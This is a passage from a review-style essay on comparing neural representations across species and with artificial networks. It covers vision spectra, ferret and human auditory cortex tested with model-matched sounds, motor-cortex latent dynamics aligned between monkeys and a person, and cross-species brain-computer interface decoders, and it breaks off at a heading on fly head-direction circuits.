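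Kong and colleagues then measured two image networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which give noiseless responses. Their exponents were well below 1. By the smoothness argument, such networks should be sensitive to tiny changes in an image, and a change too small for a person to see can indeed make them misclassify it. Versions trained to resist such changes had slightly higher exponents, though still much less than 1, and predicted macaque V1 better. They also had fewer units that preferred very fine detail. These results are consistent with the theory but are not a strong test of it, because they cover only two network designs.

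### Equal spectra, different contents

Systems A and C have the same spectrum, with variances of 4 and 0.25, but the first component is animacy in A and size in C. A system that encoded colour and weight could also have this spectrum. Randomly shuffling a brain's responses among the pictures would destroy any match in RSA but leave the PCA spectrum unchanged, because the spectrum doesn't depend on which picture evoked which response. Spectra can therefore be compared without shared stimuli, but a match is only weak evidence that two systems encode the same features.

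A power law may not require a stimulus. Pachitariu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks*, recorded from mice in complete darkness and found power laws in the cortex with exponents of 0.7 to 0.85. They obtained an exponent of about 2/3 from an untrained simulated network with random connections, as long as each connection was equally strong in both directions and the network was close to instability. When the strengths in the two directions were unrelated, the exponent was about 1.25. The study shows that generic wiring can produce a power law, but it does not explain the responses to images, because it covers only spontaneous activity, much of which cvPCA and cross-decomposition would remove.

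Similar caution applies to the human data. Gauthaman and colleagues found a roughly similar slope in a frontal region that responds only weakly to pictures, although the variance there was about ten times smaller.

To find out whether people also share the dimensions themselves, they compared responses to 766 pictures that all eight people had seen at least twice. They rotated one person's responses onto another's and calculated, for each rank *k*,

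rₖ = (variance shared between X and Y) / √(reliable variance in X × reliable variance in Y).

The correlations were high over about two orders of magnitude, though at higher ranks more of the variance was specific to one person. When the researchers lined up the brains only anatomically, without the rotation, they could detect about ten shared dimensions. The correlations are much better evidence of shared content than two similar slopes, but computing them requires subjects who saw the same pictures, and the mice and the people saw different ones.

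The same study found that reducing one person's data to its first ten components hardly changed the RSA score between two people. RSA can therefore miss most of the dimensions that people share, and a high score is weak evidence that the later dimensions match.

In *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025) extended the comparison to behaviour. They used a 66-dimensional space that other researchers had derived from about 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices, and brain scans of three people who saw 8,640 pictures from 720 categories. In both the behavioural space and the brain responses, variance fell across dimensions as a power law. The behavioural spectrum covers less than two orders of magnitude, and the method used to derive the space favours sparse, positive values, which may affect the slope.

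Their other result is more informative because it concerns what the dimensions represent. They measured how many dimensions the judgements and the brain responses shared across the 720 categories. The number increased from V1 to V4 and again in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects. The later areas therefore share more of the distinctions people make between objects, even though the spectrum is a power law in all of them.

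### Which networks fit the mouse

If mice and primates encoded similar things, the same networks should predict both. VGG16, a deep network trained to name objects in photographs, had been successful with primates, but it did badly in early attempts to predict mouse visual cortex. In *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system*, Nayebi, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested what would work better, using electrode recordings of 1,731 neurons from six visual areas. They chose the type of regression that best predicted one mouse's neurons from those of other mice, fitted it on responses to half of 118 natural scenes and tested it on the rest.

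Some of the networks learned object labels. Others learned without labels through instance recognition, a contrastive method that trains a network to tell each picture apart from all the others.

| Network | Training | Picture width in pixels | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | labels | 224 | 26.0% |
| VGG16 | labels | 64 | 33.2% |
| VGG16 | contrastive | 64 | 37.8% |
| AlexNet | labels | 64 | 37.3% |
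| AlexNet | contrastive | 64 | 41.3% |

Using smaller pictures, which suit the mouse's blurry vision, made the largest difference. Contrastive training improved both networks, and replacing VGG16 with the much shallower AlexNet also helped. The best model reached 90 per cent of the score obtained by predicting one mouse's neurons from another's, compared with 56 per cent for the original VGG16. A small untrained network scored 32.8 per cent, more than VGG16 with full-size pictures.

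Networks that recognised objects better did not resemble the mouse visual cortex more closely. VGG16 with full-size pictures classified 72 per cent of test photographs correctly, while the contrastive AlexNet classified 16 per cent. Earlier work had found that networks trained with and without labels predicted the primate visual cortex about equally well. Nayebi and colleagues conclude that the mouse has a shallow, general-purpose visual system, whereas the primate system is deeper and more specialised for categories.

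The evidence for shallowness is the weakest part of the argument. ResNet-101, a contrastive network with 101 layers, scored 39.9 per cent, close to the best model's score, and 118 scenes are too few to draw firm conclusions from such small differences. VGG16 is also only one of many networks that predict primate cortex. Ranking the same large set of networks on both species would be a better test.

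*Deep Spiking Neural Networks with High Representation Similarity Model Visual Pathways* (2023) compared networks with mouse and macaque visual cortex and identified the layer that best matched each visual area. The macaque areas showed a clear hierarchy, but the mouse areas did not. The study suggests that mouse visual cortex may contain more information unrelated to object recognition.

More recent models, called "digital twins", train directly on recordings from mouse neurons to predict how the same neurons will respond to new images or films. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight designs trained on V1 recordings from three freely moving mice. The designs that predicted the neurons better had flatter spectra in their hidden layers (*r* = −0.81), which brought them closer to the exponent of about 1 reported for mice. All eight were still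 steeper than that, though Pospisil and Pillow estimate that the mouse exponent is about 1.2 for the later components.

Yet two of the twins with almost the same prediction scores, 0.527 and 0.533, differed in how well a simple linear readout could identify which of eight orientations a striped pattern had. The readout was correct 78 per cent of the time with one twin and 61 per cent with the other. Accurate predictions do not guarantee a realistic spectrum either. Lima and colleagues cite 2025 work by Liscai and others, in which twins predicted single neurons well but did not reproduce the geometry of the population. Training the twins to match that geometry made their predictions of single neurons worse.

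## Natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex

Humans and ferrets appear to process natural sounds similarly at an early stage in the cortex but differently at a later one. In *Distinct higher-order representations of natural sounds in human and ferret auditory cortex*, Landemard, Bimbard and colleagues (2021) played ferrets the same recordings of speech, music and everyday sounds that people had heard in an earlier brain-imaging experiment. They also played synthetic versions that shared some of each recording's acoustic statistics but often sounded quite different. Throughout the ferrets' auditory cortex, a recording and its closest synthetic version evoked nearly the same response. In people, this was true of the primary auditory cortex, an early stage of cortical processing, but the non-primary areas around it responded much more strongly to real speech and music than to the synthetic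 versions.

### Matching sounds on chosen statistics

Speech differs from other sounds in its typical range of frequencies, its rise and fall in loudness at roughly the rate of syllables, and its phonemes and words. A brain region that responds strongly to speech could be responding to any of these properties, because they occur together in ordinary recordings. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated this confound with pictures. Norman-Haignere and McDermott (2018), in *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations*, addressed it by making sounds that keep some of these properties and lose the rest.

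They used a standard two-stage model of hearing. The first stage imitates the cochlea, the inner-ear organ that splits sound into frequencies, and tracks the energy in each band. The second stage measures modulations, or patterns in that energy. Temporal modulation is how quickly the energy in a band rises and falls. Spectral modulation is how the energy varies from one frequency to the next, as in the evenly spaced harmonics of a violin note.

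To make a matched sound, a program starts with noise and adjusts it until each filter in the model gives the same distribution of outputs as for the recording. The program does not control the order of those outputs in time. Matched speech therefore fluctuates at the right rates but has no proper syllables, and matched music has no melody.

An fMRI voxel responds too slowly to follow these details and in effect averages over the whole sound. If its neurons respond only to the features in the model, the recording and the matched sound should evoke the same response, whatever weight each feature has. If the responses differ, the neurons must be responding to something not in the model, though the test doesn't identify what.

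The researchers measured the difference with a normalised squared error. If *x* lists a voxel's responses to the recordings and *y* its responses to the matched sounds,

error = mean[(x − y)²] / (mean[x²] + mean[y²] − 2 mean[x] mean[y]).

The error is 0 if the responses are identical and about 1 if they are unrelated. With 36 recordings and 12 people, it was close to 0 in primary auditory cortex once the sounds matched in both kinds of modulation. It rose with distance from primary auditory cortex and approached 1 in some voxels. The rise remained when the researchers left out intelligible speech, so understanding the words does not explain it.

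### The same sounds in ferrets

Landemard and colleagues repeated the experiment in two ferrets, adding four ferret calls to the 36 recordings. They made four synthetic versions of each sound. The first matched the original only in the output of the cochlear stage. The second also matched its temporal modulation, the third its spectral modulation, and the fourth both.

The researchers recorded the responses with functional ultrasound, which sends sound pulses far above the range of hearing into the brain and detects the echoes from moving blood. Like fMRI, it measures neural activity indirectly, but its voxels were more than a thousand times smaller than those in the human study. Ultrasound does not pass easily through bone, so they replaced part of the skull with a transparent cover. The ferrets were awake and heard each ten-second sound without interruption, while the people had heard it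 in two-second pieces between bursts of scanner noise.

In both species, responses to the synthetic sounds became more like responses to the recordings as the researchers matched more features. With both kinds of modulation matched, four example voxels show the difference that remained:

| | Error in a primary voxel | Error in a non-primary voxel |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.080 | 0.67 |
| Ferret | 0.084 | 0.13 |

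These voxels are typical. For each subject, the researchers measured how steeply the error rose with distance from the centre of primary auditory cortex. Both ferrets had flatter slopes than all 12 people. The true difference is probably larger, because measuring slopes per millimetre would exaggerate any rise in a ferret's much smaller brain. In terms of embeddings, a recording and its matched version are at almost the same point in the ferret's response space, whereas real speech and music are far from their matched versions in human non-primary cortex.

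The agreement at the earlier stage is also specific enough to support predictions from one species to the other. Landemard and colleagues summarised the ferret data as eight patterns of response across the sounds, and the human data as six. They then used regression to predict each human pattern from the ferret patterns, and each ferret pattern from the human ones. The predictions captured much of the variation in responses to synthetic sounds, but not the differences between responses to real and synthetic sounds, because those differences were reliable only in humans.

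### Ferret calls

People may respond strongly to real speech and music because those sounds matter to them. If every mammal's auditory cortex responds this way to sounds that matter to the animal, ferrets should show the same effect for ferret calls. The first experiment used only four calls, which were too few to test this. A second experiment therefore used 30 calls, including fight calls and the cries of pups, along with 14 speech and 16 music recordings, and included a third ferret.

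The responses to real and matched calls were still nearly the same. The median error across the three animals was 0.053 for calls and 0.033 for speech and music, not a significant difference. One ferret had a larger error for calls (0.14, against 0.042), but even in that animal the error did not rise outside primary cortex. The differences were weak and scattered, whereas in people they are large and concentrated in particular regions.

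At least one ferret could hear the structure missing from the matched calls, so deafness to it does not explain the result. On video, the ferret with the larger error moved its face much more during real calls than during matched ones. A second ferret showed a similar but non-significant tendency (*p* = 0.07), and the third hardly moved at all. The first ferret's brain must therefore encode the difference somewhere, perhaps outside the auditory cortex or in the precise timing of spikes, which ultrasound cannot detect.

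The experiment makes it unlikely that mammals in general have a strong, localised response to the finer structure of important sounds. It does not rule out such a response in species that depend more on their calls than ferrets do.

### What correlations miss

One of the eight ferret patterns was a preference for speech, which resembled the speech preference in human non-primary cortex. But the ferret preference was just as strong for matched speech, so it reflected the frequencies and modulations typical of speech. The human preference was much weaker for matched speech. From the natural recordings alone, Landemard and colleagues could have concluded that the two preferences were alike.

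Correlation can miss the difference even when the experiment includes matched sounds. Suppose a voxel responds to four recordings with strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and to their matched versions with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The correlation is 1 even though every response has halved, while the normalised squared error is 0.6. In Norman-Haignere and McDermott's data, the error was 0.45 for the human speech pattern and 0.55 for the music pattern, compared with 0.06 to 0.26 for the other four, but the correlations for speech and music remained high.

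A related weakness of encoding models is that they can predict a response from features that don't drive it. When Norman-Haignere and McDermott used the model's features to predict responses to new natural recordings, the predictions were fairly good even in non-primary cortex. The matched sounds show that other features must drive much of the response there. The model's features predict it because they occur together with those other features in natural recordings. Adding more natural sounds didn't help, as a larger set of 165 recordings gave similar results. Testing the same regression on matched sounds revealed the problem, because the predictions then failed in non-primary cortex.

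### Possible explanations

The recording methods are unlikely to explain the difference between species. After noise removal, repeated ultrasound measurements in ferrets correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.44 for the original human scans. Landemard and colleagues also found that the correlation between voxels fell by three quarters within 1.2 millimetres in ferrets and 9.3 millimetres in people, so ultrasound was much more spatially precise. It is also hard to see how an instrument could produce a stronger response to real speech in just one part of the brain.

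The noise removal kept only eight patterns that were consistent across repeats and across slices of the brain, so it could have discarded a response confined to a very small area, though a region comparable to the human ones would probably have survived. The number of animals is also a concern. One of the paper's reviewers, Tobias Overath, called it "courageous" to generalise from two ferrets to all ferrets, and three is still a small sample.

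The choice of sounds matters more, because Norman-Haignere and McDermott had selected the 36 recordings to evoke varied responses in human auditory cortex, and half of them were speech or music. The test was therefore not equally relevant to both species, even though both heard the same sounds. *Sensitivity of the human temporal voice areas to nonhuman primate vocalizations* covers the reverse case, in which humans heard other primates' calls. It found that human voice areas responded to chimpanzee calls but hardly at all to macaque calls, partly because chimpanzee calls are acoustically closer to human voices. The second ferret experiment reduces this problem but does not remove it, because ferret calls may have less structure beyond their modulations than speech has, in which case matching would remove less from them.

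The role of experience is harder to assess. People respond this way to foreign speech, and to music without musical training, so the response does not require specific knowledge. But everyone in the study had heard speech and music since infancy. Some evidence suggests that experience affects the human responses. In *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway using deep neural networks*, networks trained on English or Mandarin predicted the cortical responses of native speakers of each language. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* (Ahmed, Downer and colleagues, 2024) describes work of this kind in which training on Mandarin instead of English improved predictions of responses to Mandarin, but only in native speakers. Two of the three ferrets had raised a litter and presumably knew pup calls well, yet only one of them had a larger error for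 calls. Landemard and colleagues suggest testing whether intensive early training could produce a more human-like response in animals.

The remaining possibility is that humans evolved an additional stage of processing for speech and music. Ferret neurons also combine sound over shorter periods than the 50 to 400 milliseconds typical of human auditory cortex, according to *Neurons in auditory cortex integrate information*. In humans, the neural populations that combine sound over the longest periods are the ones that prefer speech and music. This fits an additional stage, though the larger electrodes used in the human recordings may account for some of the difference between species. An additional human stage is the most plausible explanation so far, but the experiments do not show how much of it is inherited and how much each person acquires by listening.

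### Sounds against a background

A later experiment found a similar divergence with three other ferrets. In *Hierarchical encoding of natural sound mixtures in ferret auditory cortex*, Landemard, Bimbard and Boubenec (2025) played changing "foreground" sounds, such as speech and calls, together with steady "background" sounds. For each voxel, they correlated the responses to the mixtures with those to the foregrounds alone. A high correlation means the background has little effect on the voxel's response.

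This correlation increased from primary to non-primary cortex both in ferrets and in seven people from an earlier fMRI study. The researchers then tested whether the modulation model could predict which voxels were least affected by the background. Its predictions correlated with the measured values at 0.65 in ferrets and 0.23 in people, and judging by the significance test, every ferret scored higher than every person. The model predicted the responses themselves about equally well in both species, so a generally poor fit to the human data doesn't explain the difference.

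Attention might explain the difference between the species, because the people had to judge the loudness of the sounds while the ferrets listened passively. The researchers acknowledge that both species could have the same additional processing, and that the task may have engaged it more strongly in people.

### Networks trained on sound

Neural networks trained on sound can capture some of what the modulation model misses in humans. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* (Tuckute, Feather and colleagues, 2023) compared 19 networks with fMRI responses in two groups of people who heard 165 natural sounds. Most networks predicted the responses better than the modulation model did, most clearly for responses related to pitch, speech and music. Later layers best predicted responses in non-primary cortex. The networks did worse than the modulation model when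 their learned weights were shuffled, so their advantage came from training.

More capable networks also match the human auditory cortex better. In *Better audio representations are more brain-like*, Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on the same brain data and found correlations above 0.8 between a model's match to the brain and its overall performance on six listening tasks. This contrasts with the plateau in vision and supports the Platonic hypothesis in hearing. The range of training sounds also mattered, since a network trained only on speech matched the brain considerably worse than versions of it trained on music or mixed audio.

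Both studies used natural sounds, so they share the weakness that the matched sounds exposed. Tuckute and colleagues acknowledge this and note that testing with matched sounds generated from the networks would ideally require a separate brain experiment for each network.

Researchers fit the leading ferret models directly to neural responses instead of training them on a listening task. In *A convolutional neural network provides a generalizable model of natural sound coding*, Pennington and David (2023) predicted the responses of several hundred neurons at once and did substantially better than older models in both primary and non-primary cortex. In *A low-dimensional, generalizable encoding manifold for auditory cortex*, Parida, Wingert and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to more than 3,000 neurons and 42 hours of sound. A few dimensions summarised the model's activity and captured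 over 80 per cent of the variance when applied to other ferrets, which suggests that individual ferrets encode sounds in similar ways. The model's later layers also separated categories of sound more accurately, although the model had not been trained to do so. Ferret cortex may therefore contain useful information about categories without responding to the structure that distinguishes real speech from matched speech.

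Applying Tuckute and colleagues' networks to the public ferret data would allow a more direct comparison. If the additional stage exists only in humans, the networks' advantage over the modulation model in non-primary cortex should be much smaller in ferrets than in humans.

### Monkeys

Comparing only ferrets and humans can't show when the difference arose, or whether humans gained something or ferrets lost it. Monkeys are more closely related to humans, and many rely heavily on calls. Ahmed and colleagues recorded from the auditory cortex of three squirrel monkeys that heard English sentences and monkey calls. Networks trained to recognise human speech predicted the neurons' responses to both. For the most reliable neurons, the typical correlation between predicted and actual responses to speech was about 0.65 after correction for noise.

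As with language models and macaque vision, successful prediction does not mean the monkeys process speech as people do. Untrained networks predicted responses nearly as well when their input was already divided into frequencies, so much of the match probably reflects general acoustic features. Predictions were worse in non-primary areas, where humans and ferrets differ most.

Stronger evidence of sensitivity to finer structure comes from marmosets. *Distinct neuron populations for simple and compound calls* reports neurons in their primary auditory cortex that respond selectively to particular marmoset calls. The responses fell sharply when the experimenters deleted parts of a call or changed their order. Changing the order leaves many of a sound's average statistics intact, so these neurons probably respond to structure that matched sounds lack. Because they are scattered among other neurons,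 a method that averages over a patch of cortex could miss them. Ferrets might have such neurons too, which would narrow the difference between ferrets and humans but not remove it, because the human response is strong enough to appear in much larger voxels.

In macaques, the results depend on whether the animals are awake. Earlier studies of awake macaques found areas towards the front of the auditory cortex that prefer macaque calls. *Functional mapping of auditory responses to complex sounds under light anesthesia* used the same sounds as one of those studies in 11 lightly anaesthetised macaques and found no such preference there, although areas at earlier stages of auditory processing responded well. Light anaesthesia also largely abolished the selective responses in marmosets. The ferrets were awake, so anaesthesia cannot explain their result, but animals may still show less of this processing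 when they listen passively than when they pay attention. Landemard and colleagues suggest that marmosets would suit the matched-sound test. A human-like result with marmoset calls would mean that the additional stage is not unique to humans and may depend on how much a species uses its voice.

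## Movement in the motor cortex of mice and monkeys

In most of the comparisons so far, each system's response to a picture or sound was described by one vector, often an average over the whole response, but describing a movement requires a vector that changes with time. As a monkey reaches for a target, the population response in its motor cortex, the area that sends commands towards the muscles, traces a path through the space of possible responses. Researchers can compare the paths of two animals if they can decide which moments correspond.

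### Latent dynamics

A few dimensions capture most of the path that a neural population's activity follows over time. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of models of movement, calls these dimensions "neural modes" and the activity along them "latent variables". The path of these variables over time is the population's latent dynamics. In monkeys reaching from a central point to targets around it, three dimensions were enough to show separate clusters for the targets.

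The path that neural activity follows and its speed along that path can vary separately. In *Motor Cortex Latent Dynamics Encode Spatial and Temporal Arm Movement Parameters Independently*, Colins Rodriguez, Perich and colleagues (2024) studied three monkeys reaching to randomly placed targets. The direction of a reach determined the path of the neural activity, and the speed of the reach determined how fast the activity moved along it. Neural activity in two monkeys could therefore follow the same path but be at different points on it half a second into a reach.

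Two animals' latent variables have no common axes, so researchers usually align them with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The matched items are now moments in a movement, so "300 milliseconds after the start of a movement to the upper left target" plays the part that a shared photograph played in the visual studies. Rizzoglio, Altan and colleagues (2023), in *From monkeys to humans*, used this procedure:

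1. Reduce each animal's activity to its 13 main dimensions with principal component analysis.
2. Cut the same 1.5-second window from every trial, sort the trials by target and join them end to end.
3. Use CCA to transform both sets of latent variables so that they correlate as strongly as possible.
4. Apply the inverse of the first animal's transformation to the second animal's data, which puts the second path into the first animal's coordinates.

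A decoder that reads movement from the first animal's activity can then take the second animal's activity as input.

### Monkeys with monkeys and mice with mice

In *Preserved neural dynamics across animals performing similar behaviour*, Safaie, Chang and colleagues (2023) used this kind of alignment to test whether animals of the same species share latent dynamics. The monkeys moved a handle from a central point to surrounding targets, and the mice grasped and pulled a joystick. After alignment, the dynamics in motor cortex were similar across monkeys and across mice, and a decoder trained on one animal could predict another's movement from that second animal's neural activity. The dynamics were also similar in the striatum, an evolutionarily older structure beneath the cortex.

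Safaie and colleagues aligned monkeys with monkeys and mice with mice, but not mice with monkeys, so their claim is about individuals of the same species. The tasks would not have allowed a direct comparison between species anyway, because most of the monkeys' reaches have no counterpart in the mice's joystick pulls. The same regularity holds within each species, but mouse and monkey dynamics could still be quite different from each other.

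Rizzoglio and colleagues' experiment shows roughly how close such matches are. Three monkeys each pressed one hand against the inside of a small box, and the force at the wrist moved a cursor to one of eight targets. Electrodes recorded activity in the motor cortex and in the forearm and hand muscles during four sessions per monkey. The researchers also tested a man with a spinal cord injury who attempted the same task. The table gives R², which is negative when a prediction is worse than always guessing the average.

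| Pair | Latent variables, before alignment | Latent variables, after | Muscle activity, predicted after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same monkey, different sessions | −0.37 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Different monkeys | −1.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Monkey and human | −0.56 | 0.10 | 0.49 |

An R² of 0.25 is low, but the same monkey on another day reached only 0.34, and muscle prediction barely differed between the two comparisons. The muscle decoder probably relies on a few dimensions that align well, while the average R² covers all 13, including many that do not.

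### What shared timing can explain

A high correlation between two animals may reveal little about how they control movement. Suppose a latent variable in one animal has the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 at five moments after the signal to move, and one in another animal has the values 0, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. Their correlation is 0.95, but both may only reflect that a trial is under way. CCA makes high scores even more likely because it searches for the combinations that correlate best and, as with systems A and C, ignores how much variance each has.

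Arranging the targets in a circle also introduces the ambiguity that Takeda and colleagues described for ring-shaped spaces. CCA can undo a rotation, so the fit could be just as good if each target in one animal were paired with the next target around the circle in the other.

Rizzoglio and colleagues tested their muscle predictions on held-out trials, but this does not remove the effect of shared timing, because those trials have the same targets and time course.

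Safaie and colleagues also found similar dynamics while animals were preparing a movement but not yet making it, and could decode the planned movement across individuals. This result is more useful than the match during movement because muscle activity and the sensation of a moving arm can't easily explain it. The task could still explain it, though, since the animals were preparing for the same targets at the same stage of a trial.

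Safaie and colleagues also simulated the problem with artificial neural networks, and concluded that similar behaviour is necessary but not sufficient for similar dynamics. Networks could produce the same movement with different dynamics, so moving alike does not guarantee the match found between real animals. They attribute the match to the constraints that evolution places on how a species' brain develops. This is plausible, but the simulation shows only that other solutions exist. If most networks that learn the movement arrive at similar dynamics anyway, behaviour would still explain most of the match.

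Behaviour clearly matters in the wrist experiment, because monkeys with less similar muscle activity also had less similar latent dynamics. Rizzoglio and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict one monkey's muscle activity from another monkey's brain activity, without aligning the two brains. Only the matched targets and timing connected the two animals, yet the average R² was 0.56, slightly better than with alignment. Decoding across animals can therefore succeed even if the two brains' latent paths have different shapes, as long as both brains carry enough information about the direction and time course of the movement.

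The alignment was also tested on movements left out of the fitting. With training on four directions at right angles and testing on the diagonals between them, the aligned decoder's R² was 0.40. With training on four neighbouring directions and testing on the opposite four, it fell to −0.23. If two monkeys' dynamics differed only by a fixed linear map, four neighbouring directions should have been enough to find it. However, the muscle decoder may be partly responsible for the failure, since opposite movements use different muscles.

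Experiments without a trial structure avoid the timing problem more completely. Rizzoglio and colleagues cite studies that found similar low-dimensional structure in the hippocampus and sensorimotor cortex of different rats, during behaviours ranging from running along a track to moving freely in an arena. These studies, too, compare animals within one species.

Some studies have applied the same analysis to rodents, monkeys and humans without aligning their neural activity. For example, jPCA is a method for finding planes in which population activity rotates over time. *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling* lists its use on the motor cortex of mice, rats, monkeys and people, and on other areas, including monkey visual cortex and mouse auditory cortex. Rotation would be weak evidence of a shared code for movement, because any two signals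 that rise and fall slightly out of step trace a loop when plotted against each other. As the paper's title indicates, a wave of activity travelling across the cortex can produce rotation.

### When monkeys remember differently

If shared timing were enough for a good alignment, any task with fixed stages should produce one. In a conference abstract, *Preservation of neural dynamics across individuals during cognitive tasks*, Lazar, Safaie and Gallego (2025) studied a task that animals can solve in more than one way. Macaques saw a cue, waited through a period with no information on the screen, and then selected the target that went with the cue. During the wait, a monkey could remember either the cue (a retrospective strategy) or the target it would choose (a prospective one).

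Latent dynamics in the prefrontal cortex were less similar across monkeys than earlier studies had found in the motor system. The correlations were lowest during the wait and were closely related to how well the researchers could decode the upcoming target, which varied from monkey to monkey. Lazar and colleagues suggest that the monkeys used different strategies.

The result shows that a common timetable does not guarantee a high score. The explanation in terms of strategy is less certain, because the electrodes in one monkey may have missed the neurons that carried the memory. Both decoding and alignment would then worsen, whatever strategy the animal used. The comparison with the motor system also involves a different brain area and different experiments.

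The monkeys had developed individual fidgets that reflected what they were thinking about. When Lazar and colleagues removed the movement-related components of the dynamics, alignment between monkeys and decoding within each monkey both got worse. Some of the similarity between the monkeys in a supposedly cognitive area was therefore related to movement.

### Aligning a monkey with a person

The last row of the table compares a human and a monkey directly. In Rizzoglio and colleagues' study, a man with electrodes in his motor cortex tried to press with his wrist as a cursor moved automatically to each target. His muscle activity could not serve as a reference, so the researchers measured how well his brain activity predicted the muscle activity of a monkey doing the task.

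The R² of 0.49 for muscles is impressive, but the R² of 0.10 for the latent variables is much lower than between monkeys. The human participant's responses varied more from trial to trial, partly because he had no normal feedback from the movement and tended to anticipate the signal to start. This may explain the weaker match without any difference between the species. Other choices favoured a match, because the researchers used the monkey session with the best decoding and reported the best result from a range of time offsets between the two recordings. With one person and one monkey session, the comparison shows that partial alignment is possible, but it can't establish how far the two species differ.

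### Decoders trained on monkeys and used on people

Engineers have a practical reason to transfer decoders between species. A brain–computer interface lets a paralysed person write or speak by decoding brain activity recorded by implanted electrodes, but few people have such implants, and recordings from monkeys are much more plentiful.

*Generalizable, real-time neural decoding with hybrid state-space models* (Ryoo, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) describes POSSM, a network trained on recordings of more than 24,000 units (single neurons or small groups) from 140 sessions in which monkeys made reaching movements. For each spike, POSSM receives the unit it came from and the time it occurred. Every unit has its own learned vector, so the network can accept any number of units. It condenses the spikes in each 50-millisecond chunk into one vector, which a recurrent network combines with information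 from earlier chunks to predict the hand's movement.

Ryoo and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, trying three designs for its recurrent part, on recordings from a person who imagined writing characters and drawing lines. *Leveraging unlabelled data for generalizable neural population decoding* (Mao, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a successor called MOJO. MOJO also learns to reconstruct hidden stretches of neural activity, so it can use neural recordings that have no accompanying behavioural data.

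| Network | Accuracy without monkey data | Accuracy with monkey pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| POSSM, S4D | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| POSSM, Mamba | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| POSSM, GRU | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| MOJO, GRU | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Even the smallest gain cuts errors by about a third. Mao and colleagues' two versions had the same number of parameters, so a larger network does not explain their gain.

POSSM also decoded attempted speech, but without any pre-training on monkeys. In *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether such pre-training helps. They pre-trained a network to reconstruct hidden stretches of neural activity, either on about 98 hours of human recordings alone or on those plus about 269 hours from monkeys making arm, hand and finger movements. They then fine-tuned it to identify phonemes, the sounds that make up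 words, for two participants, T12 and T15. The table gives the phoneme error rate, so lower is better.

| Participant and task | No pre-training | Human data | Human and monkey data |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12, attempted speech | 17.26% | 15.95% | 14.39% |
| T15, attempted speech | 8.87% | 7.61% | 7.12% |
| T12, imagined speech | 25.01% | 19.63% | 18.08% |
| T15, imagined speech | 21.21% | 18.83% | 17.94% |

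Monkey data helped in every case, even though monkeys do not speak. Zhang and colleagues conclude that human data helps more, probably because it includes tasks closer to speech. However, for T12's attempted speech, adding the monkey data reduced errors slightly more than adding the human data had, with nearly three times as many hours of data.

### Why useful transfer is weaker evidence

Ryoo and colleagues interpret the handwriting result as evidence that neural dynamics learned from monkeys generalise across species and tasks. But a network pre-trained on millions of spikes may simply have learned how to smooth irregular firing, combine many noisy units and track changes over time. Those abilities would be useful with almost any recording, whether or not the two brains encode movement in the same geometry.

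Mao and colleagues' other experiments support this explanation. They trained one network on neural activity from both monkeys making reaching movements and mice looking at pictures. Including the monkey data helped the network learn faster to identify which picture a mouse was seeing. It also made the network's vectors for mouse neurons more informative about each neuron's brain region, raising the accuracy of identifying the region by 2.5 per cent. Reaching and looking at pictures have little in common, so the benefit must come mostly from general properties of neural activity.

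Fine-tuning also gives the network a lot of freedom. In the handwriting test, it learned new vectors for the human units and adjusted all its other weights, using examples labelled with the correct character. Rizzoglio and colleagues kept the monkey's decoder fixed and fitted only a linear alignment, so their success depended more on the two brains having similar dynamics. Ryoo and colleagues tried a stricter method on a monkey absent from the pre-training data, learning new vectors for its units and for each session while freezing the rest of the network. With the GRU design, the R² for hand velocity was 0.87, compared with 0.89 for networks trained only on that monkey. The same test on human handwriting would tell us more about shared dynamics than full fine-tuning does, although freely learned vectors could still hide some differences.

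Zhang and colleagues also found that speech decoding was significantly worse with labelled data pooled from several people than with one person's data, although pre-training on unlabelled data from several people had helped. They suspect that the relation between neural activity and behaviour varies between individuals, and that their networks could not correct for it.

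## The sense of direction in flies, fish and mice

Every animal that moves has a heading, the direction it faces, whereas a monkey's reach has no counterpart in a fish. Researchers can therefore compare how flies, fish and mice encode heading, even though flies and mice last shared an ancestor more than 550 million years ago.

### Heading as a position on a ring

A head-direction cell fires most when the animal faces that cell's preferred direction, wherever the animal is. In a toy example with four cells, a cell that prefers direction *p* fires at rate 1 + cos(θ − *p*) when the animal's heading is θ.

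| Heading | North cell | East cell | South cell | West cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| north | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| east | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| south | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| west | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the table, responses to neighbouring headings are 2 units apart, and responses to opposite headings are 2.8 units apart. As the animal turns, its population response moves along a circle through these four points and returns to the start after a full turn.

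A useful compass must also work when the animal can't see any landmarks. Theorists proposed in the 1990s that a network called a ring attractor could do this. Its cells can be pictured in a circle, ordered by preferred direction. Cells with similar preferences excite each other, which keeps an active group firing, while inhibition between distant cells prevents a second group from forming. This leaves a single "bump" of activity. Because the connections follow the same pattern all the way round, the bump is equally stable at every position. The network is called an "attractor" because its activity returns to a stable bump after a disturbance.

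Two other sets of cells move the bump. A cell in the clockwise set receives input from one position on the ring, fires only during clockwise turns and excites the next position clockwise. The other set does the same in the anticlockwise direction. The network thus adds up the animal's turns, but its errors also add up unless landmarks correct them.

### A visible ring in the fly

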